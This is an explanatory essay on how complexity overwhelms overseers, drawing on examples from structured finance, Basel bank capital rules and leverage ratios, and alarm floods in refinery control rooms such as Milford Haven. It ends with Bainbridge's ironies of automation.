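People who notice that they don't understand an asset can refuse to trade it. Carlin, Kogan and Lowery studied this in *Trading Complex Assets* (2011) with 70 students, most of them economics majors. The students saw the contents and prices of four baskets of securities and had three minutes to work out the value of one security. For example, if a basket with one A and one D costs 30, and an A alone costs 10, then D is worth 20. Students found the correct value 72 percent of the time in simple rounds and 31 percent in complex ones.

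Each student then bargained with an anonymous partner. The security was always worth more to the buyer than to the seller, so both could gain from a trade at the right price. Pairs captured 81 percent of the possible gains in simple rounds and 73 percent in complex ones. Giving students three attempts to bargain instead of one raised that share from 73 to 84 percent in simple rounds, but only from 72 to 73 percent in complex ones.

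Mistakes about value do not seem to be the whole reason. Students who solved both kinds of problem correctly still bid more cautiously in the complex rounds. In separate sessions, Carlin and colleagues replaced the puzzles with clues and told students how reliable the clues were. Less reliable clues did not significantly reduce the gains from trade. The researchers infer that people who struggled with a puzzle feared their partner had solved it. The experiment did not test this fear directly, and students playing for about $15 may behave differently from professional traders.

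Professional investors became this cautious only after the losses began. According to Coval and colleagues, banks' quarterly issuance of structured products fell from about $100 billion at the peak in 2006 and 2007 to less than $5 billion in early 2008. Before that, an AAA rating had let buyers treat a complicated security like a familiar bond.

### Bad loans that no buyer can find

A bank could in theory deceive even buyers who know the correct default rates and can see everything it sells. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) uses a simplified market to show how. The figures below are invented to illustrate the paper's argument.

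1. A bank has 1,000 classes of loans, grouped by features such as location and credit score. It knows that 100 of them are "lemons", in which every loan will default. Buyers know roughly how many lemon classes there are, but not which ones. Other loans default half the time.
2. The bank packages the loans into many securities of 100 loans each. A security pays in full unless more than 65 of its loans default.
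3. If the bank mixes the loans at random, an average security contains 10 lemons, and about 2 percent of the securities fail.
4. The bank instead puts 30 lemons into every third security and none into the others. About 45 percent of the loaded securities now fail and almost none of the others do, so the overall failure rate is about 15 percent. The loans are exactly the same as before.

To detect this, buyers must find a set of classes that appear together too often in some of the securities. They cannot check every set, because the number of ways to choose 100 classes out of 1,000 has 140 digits. A cleverer search would probably find the crude pattern in this example. In larger pools, though, a much smaller excess of lemons is enough to cause failures and leaves a fainter pattern. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can find such patterns in general. Some have proposed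 encryption based on this difficulty, as a shorter account by Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge explains.

The simulated ratings failed because somebody had assumed the wrong default rate. Here the buyers' model is correct, but the check is too computationally complex for them to carry out. An honest bank has no simple way to prove its innocence either, and in some versions of the model buyers cannot prove the deception even after they lose money. So full disclosure may not be enough for an overseer when a fault is easy to hide but very hard to find.

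The argument shows only what is possible and doesn't establish what banks did. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to test with historical data, partly because banks did not publish all their trades. The argument also depends on an unproved assumption about how hard the search is, which could be false, as the accompanying commentary *Technical Perspective* points out.

Extra layers can also make honest valuation require too much computation. *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* considers options on other options, where valuing each layer requires knowing the value of the one below to within one part in a thousand. The number of queries grows by a factor of about a million per layer, from around 10¹⁸ for three layers to 10²⁴ for four.

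### House prices and paid ratings

Even the 6-point difference that Ghent and colleagues found is small compared with an average default rate of 37 percent. A more familiar explanation for the losses is that everyone misjudged house prices and agencies gave generous ratings because the issuers paid them.

The mistake about house prices is well documented. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a call in March 2007 in which Fitch said that its model assumed steadily rising prices. If prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year for an extended period, the model would "break down completely", and the damage might reach securities rated AA or AAA. Many sellers were wrong too. When the market collapsed, investment banks still held hundreds of billions of dollars in low-quality assets, which suggests that they had not simply passed known risks on to buyers.

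A fall in house prices makes more borrowers default and do so at the same time. These effects correspond to the two errors in the two-loan example. House prices can therefore explain most of the losses, while tranching explains why the losses reached claims that were supposed to be nearly risk-free. Neither explains why complex deals did worse than simpler ones from the same year and even the same bank.

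The agencies' incentives were also poor. Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from structured products in 2006, and an analyst at one agency wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". But issuers also pay agencies to rate ordinary company bonds, so payment alone cannot explain why structured products went so wrong. Complexity may have made the conflict of interest more harmful, since investors could not easily recognise a generous rating. *Complexity in Structured Finance* (Valkanov and Ghent, 2014), an earlier version of the study of mortgage deals, reports that agencies were more lenient with complex deals.

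Consulting several agencies protected investors less than it seemed to. All three large agencies used versions of the same statistical model, and they disagreed about fewer than 2 percent of the AAA securities in Ghent and colleagues' sample. If the agencies shared a wrong assumption, their ratings could all be wrong together. Rating agencies did some of the checking for buyers, as independent brokers may have done in Brazil, but they were less reliable because they depended on issuers for income.

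Even an accurate rating estimates only how likely a security is to fail, or how much investors can expect to lose, and not whether the losses would come in a bad economy. A company bond often fails because of that company's bad luck, whereas a senior tranche of a large pool fails mainly when the whole economy is doing badly and investors can least afford the loss. Investors who compared the two by rating alone accepted too little interest for the tranche.

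### Risk retention and simpler securities

Coval and colleagues recommend that agencies allow for uncertainty in their estimates. If an agency thinks the two loans' default chance is equally likely to be 10 or 20 percent, it should put the risk of the senior claim at 2.5 percent, the average of 1 and 4, instead of 1 percent. On the same basis, the second-layer claim has a risk of 8.3 percent. Far fewer securities would then earn an AAA rating, so issuers would be unlikely to welcome the change.

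After the crisis, the United States and the EU required sellers to keep some of the risk, usually 5 percent. In theory, a bank that keeps the junior claim shows that it trusts its loans. Arora and colleagues explain that this reasoning works for a single security, but not when a bank sells many and can choose which loans go into each. Before the crisis, issuers usually kept the most junior claim anyway, and this gave them a reason to direct cash away from senior investors. Keeping an equal share of every tranche avoids that conflict, but it doesn't help if the seller shares the buyers' mistaken view of house prices.

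Standardisation tackles the complexity itself. Since 2019, the EU has had a label for "simple, transparent and standardised" (STS) securitisations, and banks can hold less capital against those that carry it. A qualifying pool may not contain tranches of other securitisations, which rules out the second layer that was so fragile in the simulations. The evidence on deal complexity gives some support for this approach. Securities from the American government-sponsored mortgage companies had simple structures and did far better in the crisis, but those companies also guaranteed them against default, so simplicity may not be the reason.

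The STS label does not make the underlying loans safe. If investors rely on it as they once relied on AAA ratings, and the standard overlooks a common risk, they could all misjudge that risk at once. The firms that certify compliance will therefore need supervision, as rating agencies did.

The European Commission proposed changes to the securitisation rules in June 2025, and negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU securitisation deal balances simpler lending with tougher risk controls* (2026), the agreement would strengthen the STS label, put the certifying firms under EU-level supervision and add a new category of "resilient" securitisations. It would also lower capital requirements for low-risk positions while keeping higher ones for riskier positions.

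## Bank capital rules and the case for simple measures

Banks held many of the mortgage securities that failed, and their survival depended largely on how much capital they had. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it does not have to repay, mostly its shareholders' investment and past profits. A bank with assets of €100 million and debts of €94 million has €6 million of capital, so it can lose that much before it owes more than it owns.

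Bank supervisors try to identify banks with too little capital before they fail. Since the 1980s, they have relied on increasingly detailed rules. In the financial crisis, however, a much simpler measure predicted which of the largest banks would fail better than those rules did.

### Two ratios for one small bank

The leverage ratio is a bank's capital divided by its total assets. The risk-weighted ratio divides capital by a smaller total, in which safer assets count for less. Under Basel I, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital, cash counted for nothing, mortgages for half their value and company loans for their full value. Banks had to hold capital of at least 8 percent of this weighted total.

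Suppose a bank has €10 million in cash, €50 million in mortgages and €40 million in company loans. Its weighted assets are €65 million (0 + 25 + 40). With €6 million of capital, its risk-weighted ratio is 6/65, or 9.2 percent, and its leverage ratio is 6/100, or 6 percent. The table compares this bank with two others that have the same capital:

| € million | Mixed bank | Mortgage lender | Company lender |
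|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mortgages | 50 | 150 | 0 |
| Company loans | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Total assets | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Weighted assets | 65 | 75 | 100 |
| Capital | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Risk-weighted ratio | 9.2% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Leverage ratio | 6.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |

The mortgage lender just meets the Basel I minimum, but a loss of 4 percent on its assets would wipe out its capital. If mortgages turn out to be riskier than their weight implies, the risk-weighted ratio will have made the bank look safer than it was. The company lender fails the minimum, yet its leverage ratio is the same as the mixed bank's, because that ratio doesn't depend on what kinds of assets a bank owns.

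### From 30 pages to 616

Basel I was 30 pages long and had five risk weights, so anyone could work out a bank's capital ratio with pen and paper. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, traces how the rules grew from there. In 1996 the Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes the agreements, let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. Basel II extended this to loans in 2004 and ran to 347 pages. Basel III followed in 2010, after the financial crisis, and brought the total to 616 pages, including Basel II and an interim revision.

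Basel II was meant to match capital to risk much more closely than Basel I did. Under Basel I, a bank needed £8 of capital for any £100 company loan. Under Basel II's simpler option, it needed between £1.60 and £12, depending on the borrower's credit rating. That option therefore relied on the kind of rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities. Under the more advanced option, a bank sorted its borrowers into grades, estimated each grade's chance of default over the next year and put the estimates into a formula meant to set capital high enough that losses would exceed it in only one year out of a thousand.

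For a large bank, the number of calculations rose from fewer than ten to several million. Many depended on estimates from short histories, typically 20 to 30 years for loans and less than five for market prices, although serious banking crises can be decades apart.

Supervisors also had far more to read. When Britain introduced regulatory reporting in 1974, a bank's return could have about 150 entries. George Blunden, later deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote on the proposal that "we may miss the wood from the trees". By 2012 British banks had to fill in more than 7,500 cells. Britain also went from one supervisor for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 to one for every 300 in 2011. According to Haldane and Madouros, no regulator foresaw the crisis.

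### Which ratio predicted failure

Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. Over the following years, 37 collapsed or needed a government rescue. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratios of these 37 banks did not differ significantly from those of the survivors. Their leverage ratios were lower by an average of 1.2 percentage points, a clear difference for a ratio that was often only 3 to 5 percent. In a statistical model that included both ratios, only the leverage ratio helped predict failure.

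The result was reversed among 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks may be simple enough for detailed risk weights to work well. Their other explanation is that American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets, and only the risk-weighted ratio would reflect this.

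Their further test gives little support to the idea that complicated methods suit simple banks. They used five common indicators of a bank's health to predict failures among these American banks. A model that combined all five, fitted to a random sample of 100 banks, was worse at predicting whether other banks would fail than a forecast that gave every bank the same chance of failing. With a sample of 1,000, the model beat that forecast but still did worse than a single indicator of how much cash and other easily sold assets a bank held.

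*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) extended the study of large banks to 116 banks, 42 of which failed, in 25 countries. They report that the leverage ratio was less informative for the large American banks than for the others. Most other countries had no leverage requirement at the time, so this difference supports the explanation that the ratio becomes a worse guide once banks have to meet it.

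They compared eleven indicators by choosing the cutoff for each that best separated failing banks from survivors. The best cutoff for the leverage ratio was 4.15 percent, which would have flagged the mortgage lender in the example. It caught 74 percent of the failing banks and wrongly flagged 35 percent of the survivors, a gap of 39 percentage points. For the risk-weighted ratio, the gap was about 22 points. Simple measures of how a bank borrowed also tended to do better than complex ones. A bank's total borrowing from financial markets and other institutions was about as informative as the leverage ratio, while a measure that weighted every source of funding by its stability had a gap of only about 14 points.

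This is weaker evidence against complex rules than it appears. Banks still reported their 2006 capital under Basel I, as Aikman and colleagues point out, so the ratio that predicted failure badly was calculated using the handful of weights in that 30-page agreement. The comparison shows that those weights made the measure worse, but not how well Basel II's models would have predicted failure.

### When simple rules do better

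Simple rules can predict better than complicated ones even when the complicated ones use more of the relevant facts. Aikman and colleagues explain this by dividing the error of a prediction into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains on average because a method is too simple or otherwise wrong. Variance measures how much a method's predictions change from one sample of data to another, and noise is error that no method can remove. A flexible method usually has little bias, but when data are scarce it fits chance patterns in the sample, which raises its variance.

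They illustrate this with a year of temperatures in London. The task was to recover the underlying curve for the whole year from 30 noisy daily readings. A very flexible curve (a polynomial of degree ten) could follow the readings closely, but it was further from the true pattern than a curve of degree two, even though degree two was too simple to be right. A curve of degree three came closest.

To see which side of this trade-off capital rules fall on, Aikman and colleagues simulated a bank's loans to companies, using default rates from 1920 to 2011. They drew ten-year blocks of this history at random and joined them into 100 artificial histories of 100,000 periods each. For each period, they calculated the bank's required capital under Basel I, the simpler option in Basel II, and a Basel II model that estimated default rates from the previous five years.

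Losses on the whole portfolio never exceeded the capital that the two simpler approaches required, but they exceeded the capital that the model-based approach required about once in a hundred years, ten times as often as the formula was designed to allow. After a few years with few defaults, the earlier defaults dropped out of the model's data and the requirement fell, so the bank had too little capital when defaults rose again.

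The model also required a third less capital overall, which would make shortfalls more likely under any method. But the simpler Basel II weights still did better when the researchers rescaled them to require the same average capital as the model. In further simulations, the models tended to do worse as extreme losses became more common relative to ordinary ones.

The models were better for the riskiest loans, where defaults were frequent enough to learn from. Losses on those loans exceeded capital in about 6 percent of years with the model and 30 percent under Basel I, although the model required much more capital. The models also improved with more data, and needed about 20 years of it to meet their target for a typical portfolio. But a longer history doesn't always help, because the economy can change so much that old default rates become misleading.

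Aikman and colleagues added a simple rule to the model so that no estimated default rate could fall below half its historical average. In the simulations, this removed all the shortfalls on loans rated AA to B, usually with less capital than the simpler Basel II option required. The model's estimates could still rise with evidence of higher risk, but a few good years could no longer make a loan look almost safe.

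### A decision tree for supervisors

One number cannot cover every way a bank can fail. Aikman and colleagues therefore tried a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions in which an answer can settle the matter at once. Doctors have used such a tree to decide which patients with chest pain need intensive care. The version for banks has four questions:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1 percent? If so, flag the bank.
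2. Is the stock-market value of the bank less than 16.8 percent of its risk-weighted assets? If so, flag it.
3. Has it borrowed less than about $177 billion from markets and other institutions, which can withdraw their money quickly? If so, pass it.
4. Are its loans more than 1.4 times its customers' deposits? If so, flag it. Otherwise, pass it.

The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7 percent at the end of 2006, so the first question alone flagged it, although some of its other figures looked healthy. It later needed a large rescue. The American bank Wachovia was cleared at the last question but failed anyway, partly because it had lent heavily to risky mortgage borrowers, which none of the questions covers.

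| Method | Catch rate | False alarms among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio alone | 74% | 35% |
| Tree with four questions | 82% | 50% |
| Tree without the third question | 87% | 63% |

In a sample of this size, the four-question tree would catch about three more failing banks than the leverage ratio alone and wrongly flag about eleven more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if missing a failing bank is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, which it easily is if a flag only leads to a closer inspection. But if half of all sound banks are flagged, supervisors may start to take flags less seriously.

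These rates come from the same banks the researchers used to set the cutoffs. In a fairer test, they built trees and conventional statistical models from 70 percent of the banks and tested them on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. Neither method was consistently better. The conventional model did better than trees built by an algorithm when the data included market borrowing, and tended to do worse without it. A tree the researchers arranged by economic judgment slightly outperformed the algorithm's trees.

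So the tree's main advantage was that people could understand it. A supervisor can tell a bank's managers exactly which answer led to the flag, and can see which dangers the questions leave out. A statistical model's coefficients are much harder to discuss this way.

### Students with small rulebooks

Supervisors have to apply the rules correctly as well as predict failure. Colliard and Georg measured how often people apply them correctly. They invited 191 finance students at the French business school HEC Paris, and 125 took part. All had taken an 18-hour course on financial regulation that included the Basel I calculation.

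A program generated 38 small rulebooks by randomly varying the rules of Basel I, and the researchers corrected contradictions and ambiguities by hand. Each student saw an invented bank's balance sheet beside a rulebook and had to calculate the bank's risk-weighted assets. Students did one practice round with feedback, then nine more without it. The balance sheet stayed the same across rounds while the rulebook changed. Students earned a third of a bonus point towards their exam for each correct answer, plus two points for finishing.

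The students answered 67.9 percent of the questions correctly. Accuracy varied widely between rulebooks, from 37.5 to 100 percent in the 2023 draft, which left out seven students who had taken the test more than once.

Colliard and Georg then asked which features of a rulebook predicted its difficulty. Length alone explained 27 percent of the variation in accuracy between rulebooks. Adding a measure they call "quantity" raised the figure to 42 percent. Quantity counts the words that impose an obligation, such as "shall", so it roughly counts the rules. Once they controlled for it, length no longer had a clear relation to accuracy.

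In the 2023 draft, Colliard and Georg also estimate that one more rule lowered the chance of a correct answer from 68.6 to 53.8 percent, for the same student and a text of the same length. The average rulebook had just under five rules. An additional concept, such as a new type of borrower, added about 13 seconds to the average of 132 that students needed for a correct answer, but did not clearly make mistakes more likely. Overseers who take longer are therefore not necessarily making more errors, and those who finish quickly may have missed a rule.

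Professional supervisors have more practice than these students, and banks use software for such calculations. But a person still has to translate the rules into software, and a mistake there affects every later result. The experiment also covered only very small rulebooks, so the loss of 15 percentage points per rule cannot apply to a rulebook with hundreds of rules.

The published 2025 version adds evidence from banks. It compares the features of regulations with a European Banking Authority survey that asked banks which rules cost them most. According to HEC Paris' *Why Longer Regulations Aren't Necessarily More Complex* (2026), the number of rules accounted for 89 percent of the differences in cost, while length accounted for almost none. Large and medium-sized banks were most sensitive to the number of rules. Small banks had more trouble with the number of concepts, perhaps because they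 are exempt from many requirements but must still understand the text to find out which.

Costs are not the same as mistakes, and banks have an interest in complaining about rules they dislike. Still, the survey and the experiment both suggest that problem complexity, the number of separate rules, matters more than the length of the text. This weakens the argument from page counts. The text grew from 30 pages to 616, but cutting it back to 300 would achieve little if all the rules stayed.

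### Capture by sophistication

Complex rules can also give a bank power over the people who supervise it. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry wins over its regulators with favours or the prospect of jobs. The economists Hakenes and Schnabel modelled a different route to capture, which Colliard and Georg describe as "capture by sophistication".

In the model, a bank argues for lighter requirements. A regulator with enough expertise can tell good arguments from bad ones. A regulator without it could reject every argument that seems too difficult, or ask for an explanation, but either response might reveal the lack of expertise. To protect their reputation, such regulators approve claims they do not understand. A bank with a weak case therefore benefits from making its argument complicated.

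The failure would be hard to see from outside. Suppose 100 banks ask to use their own risk models, and 20 of the models are bad. A regulator who can follow only half of the arguments, and approves the models whose arguments they can't follow, rejects ten bad models for sound reasons and no good ones. The other ten bad models look like the good ones until the banks suffer losses.

Colliard and Georg's model is theoretical, and they knew of no tests of it or of similar theories when they wrote. But it identifies a cause of bad approvals that more information would not fix. The regulator in the model already has the bank's whole argument and needs a way to say "I don't understand this" without suffering for it. A rule that puts the burden of explanation on the bank might help, and so might a limit that applies no matter how good the argument sounds.

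Legislators may face a similar problem. In another model that Colliard and Georg discuss, when members of parliament find a proposed regulation hard to study, they rely more on their existing opinion of the regulator who wrote it. This resembles behavioral attenuation, with that opinion as the default.

### What a leverage ratio misses

If supervisors looked only at the leverage ratio, they would encourage banks to take more risk. The mixed bank and the company lender in the first table need the same capital under that rule. Company loans usually pay more interest than cash or mortgages, so the mixed bank could raise its expected profit by switching to company loans. Basel I had a milder version of this weakness because it gave all mortgages the same weight, so a bank had a reason to keep the riskiest ones, which paid the most.

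Ignoring risk altogether also throws away information that is easy to obtain. Aikman and colleagues accept that exact default rates are hard to estimate, but a mortgage for 95 percent of a house's value is plainly riskier than one for 25 percent. A supervisor can use that ranking without estimating either risk to a fraction of a percent.

Complex rules are also open to manipulation. Banks that calculate their own risk weights have a reason to choose estimates that lower them, and the more estimates there are, the harder it is for a supervisor to notice. Risk weights on mortgages fell as low as 5 percent at some European banks. At that weight, an 8 percent capital requirement means 40 cents of capital for every €100 of mortgages. Sweden responded by setting a minimum mortgage weight of 25 percent and Norway by setting one of 35 percent, which raise the required capital to €2 and €2.80.

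Complexity may also have a benefit that comparing prediction errors leaves out, which is that detailed rules can treat banks according to their actual business. In a paper for a European Central Bank conference, Giannetti (2026) concludes that theory alone cannot settle whether regulatory complexity does more harm than good. Politicians may add poorly designed rules after a crisis to show that they are acting, but regulators still don't know how much complexity they could remove without making the rules less effective.

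### The leverage ratio as a backstop

Few supporters of simple measures want to abolish risk weights. Aikman and colleagues recommend adding a leverage requirement to the risk-weighted one, so that a bank has to pass both. Each rule limits a way of gaming the other, since the risk-weighted rule constrains a bank that lends to companies, and the leverage rule limits how far a bank can grow by holding assets with low risk weights. Basel III introduced a minimum leverage ratio of 3 percent as this kind of backstop.

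A minimum leverage ratio works as a backstop only if it is set high enough. In Aikman and colleagues' sample, the median leverage ratio of the banks that failed was 3.46 percent, so more than half of them would have met a 3 percent minimum. Basel III's 3 percent is more demanding than the same figure in 2006, because it defines capital more strictly and counts some commitments that do not appear among a bank's assets, but the mortgage lender in the example would probably still pass.

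If a leverage requirement meant as a backstop is set too high, it becomes the main rule and brings back the incentive to take risks. American regulators gave this reason when they eased the requirement for the country's largest banks in November 2025, saying it had discouraged low-risk business such as trading government bonds. The old requirement was 5 percent for a whole banking group and 6 percent for the insured banks within it. Since April 2026, it has been 3 percent plus an amount that depends on the group's importance to the financial system, with the total capped at 4 percent for the insured banks.

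Since 2020, small American banks, those with less than $10 billion in assets, have been able to opt out of risk-weighted requirements if they meet a much simpler one, a high leverage ratio. The minimum was originally 9 percent, and in November 2025 regulators proposed lowering it to 8. The crisis data would suggest the opposite policy, because the leverage ratio predicted failure badly among small American banks. The higher requirement partly makes up for this, because a bank with more capital can survive more of the losses that a crude measure does not predict.

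In December 2025, the ECB recommended that the EU keep the 3 percent minimum but combine the additional leverage requirements into a single buffer. Regulators are also trying to reduce the amount that banks report. The EBA counts about 92,000 defined data points in its reporting framework, of which 45,000 can apply to small and simple banks. In 2026 it proposed to cut the total by about half, according to RegTech Analyst's *EBA plans simpler reporting framework for EU banks*, and invited comments until July. If Colliard and Georg are right, the benefit to banks and supervisors will depend on how many rules and concepts are removed along with the data points.

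## Alarm overload in the Milford Haven refinery control room

Bank supervisors can take weeks over a difficult decision, but operators in a refinery control room sometimes have only seconds, and the process keeps running while they think. Automatic controllers do most of the routine work, while the operators watch for trouble and step in when something goes wrong. This makes them overseers in much the same sense as people who supervise AI.

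On Sunday 24 July 1994, a storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and an explosion followed about five hours later. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for workplace safety, found in its official 1997 report that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion.

### From the storm to the explosion

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short summary of the investigation, gives this sequence:

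1. An electrical storm disturbed several parts of the plant. Lightning started a fire at the unit that distils crude oil, and the fire forced that unit to shut down.
2. During the morning, staff also shut down all the units that process its products, except the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels.
3. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, but the control system indicated that it was open. Flammable liquid kept flowing into the vessel and could not leave.
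4. Once the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, which burns off unwanted gas.
5. A drum in front of the flare separates liquid from the gas. It could not cope with so much liquid, and its outlet pipe broke.
6. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, reached something that ignited it about 110 metres away, and exploded.

The explosion disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn. They went out on Tuesday evening.

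Anyone who trusted the display had no reason to suspect the valve. The best clue was that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving, but the screens gave no overview of the process. To notice this, an operator would have had to compare separate readings while a new alarm arrived every 2.4 seconds.

Besides the alarms, HSE lists other problems that contributed to the accident, including poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the cracking unit running when it should have been shut down. The valve would have been faulty even with fewer alarms, so we cannot tell from this accident alone how much reducing them would have helped.

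### What the industry considers manageable

The industry association EEMUA published a guide to alarm systems, known as EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation (ISA) used similar figures in its standard ISA-18.2 ten years later. The trade magazine article Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives EEMUA's figures, which make the load at Milford Haven easier to judge:

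| | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Goal in normal operation | Fewer than 1 |
| Manageable in normal operation | 2 |
| Probably too many in normal operation | 5 |
| Manageable just after an upset | Fewer than 10 |
| Hard to cope with just after an upset | More than 20 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 250 |
| Milford Haven, for each operator if they shared the alarms equally | 125 |

Even if the operators had divided the work perfectly, each would have had more than six times the number of alarms that EEMUA considers hard to cope with. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives the example of an alarm flood that starts when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five.

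Many plants are close to the targets on an ordinary day. A study of 37 operator consoles found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation. But Chemical Processing also reports monthly peaks of 31 to 50 alarms per ten minutes.

Alarm floods can develop even when each alarm seems sensible to the person who adds it. Lloyd's Register, a ship-safety organisation, interviewed crews and analysed alarm data from their ships (LR, 2024). It describes the crews' heavy alarm load as an unintended consequence of combining many separate alarm requirements in one ship. Rules for banks accumulated in a similar way, but supervisors have more time to apply them than operators have to respond to a flood of alarms.

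The targets had little experimental support. David Strobhar, an engineer who specialises in how people work with industrial systems, said in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA's figures were based mostly on consensus and that ISA had essentially adopted them. The guide remains in use. Its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), adds advice on remote sites, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

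### Testing students and professional operators

The Center for Operator Performance, a group of oil companies and equipment makers that Strobhar helped found, paid for experiments at Louisiana State University to test the targets. Participants ran a simulated pipeline and had to acknowledge each alarm, then take the right corrective action.

In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, Uhack (2010) tested 39 volunteers, mostly or entirely students, with two displays, one listing alarms by time and the other grouping them by priority. Response times were about the same at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but much longer at 20. Response accuracy also differed significantly between the conditions.

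Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, then tested 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators at higher rates and for longer:

| | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 39 | 25 |
| Length of each test | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Alarms per ten minutes | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 | 15, 20, 25, 30 |
| Share of alarms with high priority | One third | 5 percent |
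| Where responses became clearly slower | Between 10 and 20 | Between 25 and 30 |
| Gain from grouping by priority | About 40 percent at 20 alarms | Not statistically significant |

The professionals took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. At 30 alarms per ten minutes, a new one arrives every 20 seconds. An operator who handles them one at a time, at 26 seconds each, gets through about 23 in ten minutes and leaves seven waiting. After an hour, about 40 are waiting. An operator who was just keeping up can therefore fall steadily behind after a small increase in the rate, and the professionals' alarms did begin to queue at 30 per ten minutes.

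At that pace, two operators would have needed about an hour to deal with the 275 alarms at Milford Haven. In 11 minutes, they could have dealt with about 50. These figures are rough, because operators can sometimes answer several related alarms with one action, but they could not have closed so large a gap by reading faster.

Both groups kept up with the important alarms by spending less time on the unimportant ones. Grouping alarms by priority makes this easier, and it probably helped the students more because a third of their alarms had high priority. A student who received ten alarms in ten minutes saw about three with high priority, while a professional who received 30 saw one or two. *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response* (Datta, 2014) tested three displays with 31 participants, who responded fastest and most accurately with a revised version of the grouped display.

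The professionals also did part of the students' test. At 10 alarms per 10 minutes, the two groups performed about equally, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. An organisation that tests its overseers only when the workload is light may therefore fail to notice which of them can cope with a crisis.

*How to Build a Better Operator* (Hand, 2012) reports Strobhar's view that ten alarms in ten minutes is a very conservative limit and that 20 to 25 might be workable with better operators and displays. The experiments do not quite support the higher rate as a target for real plants. Participants only had to answer alarms, while real operators also talk to colleagues, adjust the process and look for causes. For the professionals, the measure that clearly changed was response speed, and an operator can respond quickly but still misunderstand what is happening. *Empirically evaluating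 and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), the journal version of the student experiment, recommends no more than one alarm per minute.

### The rate of alarms and the share that matter

Removing unimportant alarms reduces the number that arrive each minute and raises the share that are worth attention. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues varied these two factors separately to find out which change helps.

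In one experiment, 45 people without control-room experience read a scrolling list of messages from a real power plant. They had to sort each message into one of four target types or mark it as unimportant, and compare rotated shapes when they had time. A message arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2, 6 or 10 percent of the messages were targets. Five people took part in each of the nine combinations of message rate and target percentage.

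The researchers combined the catch rate, *Y*, and the share of unimportant messages that a person wrongly flagged, *X*, into one score:

score = 0.5 + (*Y* − *X*)(1 + *Y* − *X*) / (4*Y*(1 − *X*))

Someone who guesses scores 0.5, and someone who makes no mistakes scores 1. The reviewer in the earlier 1,000-item example scores 0.86. Unlike overall accuracy, this score does not reward people for approving everything when faults are rare.

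People did worse when messages arrived every second than when they arrived every four or eight seconds. The share of messages that were targets made no significant difference. So cutting the number of alarms may help mainly by giving operators more time, and a list that moves too fast to read will still be unmanageable even if most of it is relevant.

Four seconds per alarm was enough for Stanton and colleagues' participants, who only had to click on a category. The professionals on the pipeline simulator, who had to find out what was wrong and correct it, fell behind at one alarm every 20 seconds. An alarm rate that is safe for noticing problems can therefore be several times too fast for solving them.

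The finding about the share of targets is less certain. Groups of five are too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the participants had no time to grow tired of the system. Stanton and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people who get repeated false alarms start to assume the next one is false too. Over months, a low share of useful alarms could do harm that a short experiment would not detect. The same could happen to a programmer who finds that nearly all the approval requests from AI agents are harmless.

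### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Alarms are supposed to alert an operator when automatic control is no longer enough. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why the operator may be badly prepared to step in. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, perhaps because they consider people unreliable, and the tasks left to operators are often those that demand the most skill.

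Suppose operators make 1,000 adjustments a year by hand, and a new controller takes over 990 of them. The other ten are the cases its designers could not automate. The operators now get 1 percent of their former practice, and the average case is harder.

Physical control skills fade without use, so an operator who takes over may push the process too far one way and then the other. Operators also learn how the plant behaves mainly by trying things and seeing the results, and they find this knowledge harder to recall if they seldom use it. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

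An operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has to make the first decisions without that knowledge.

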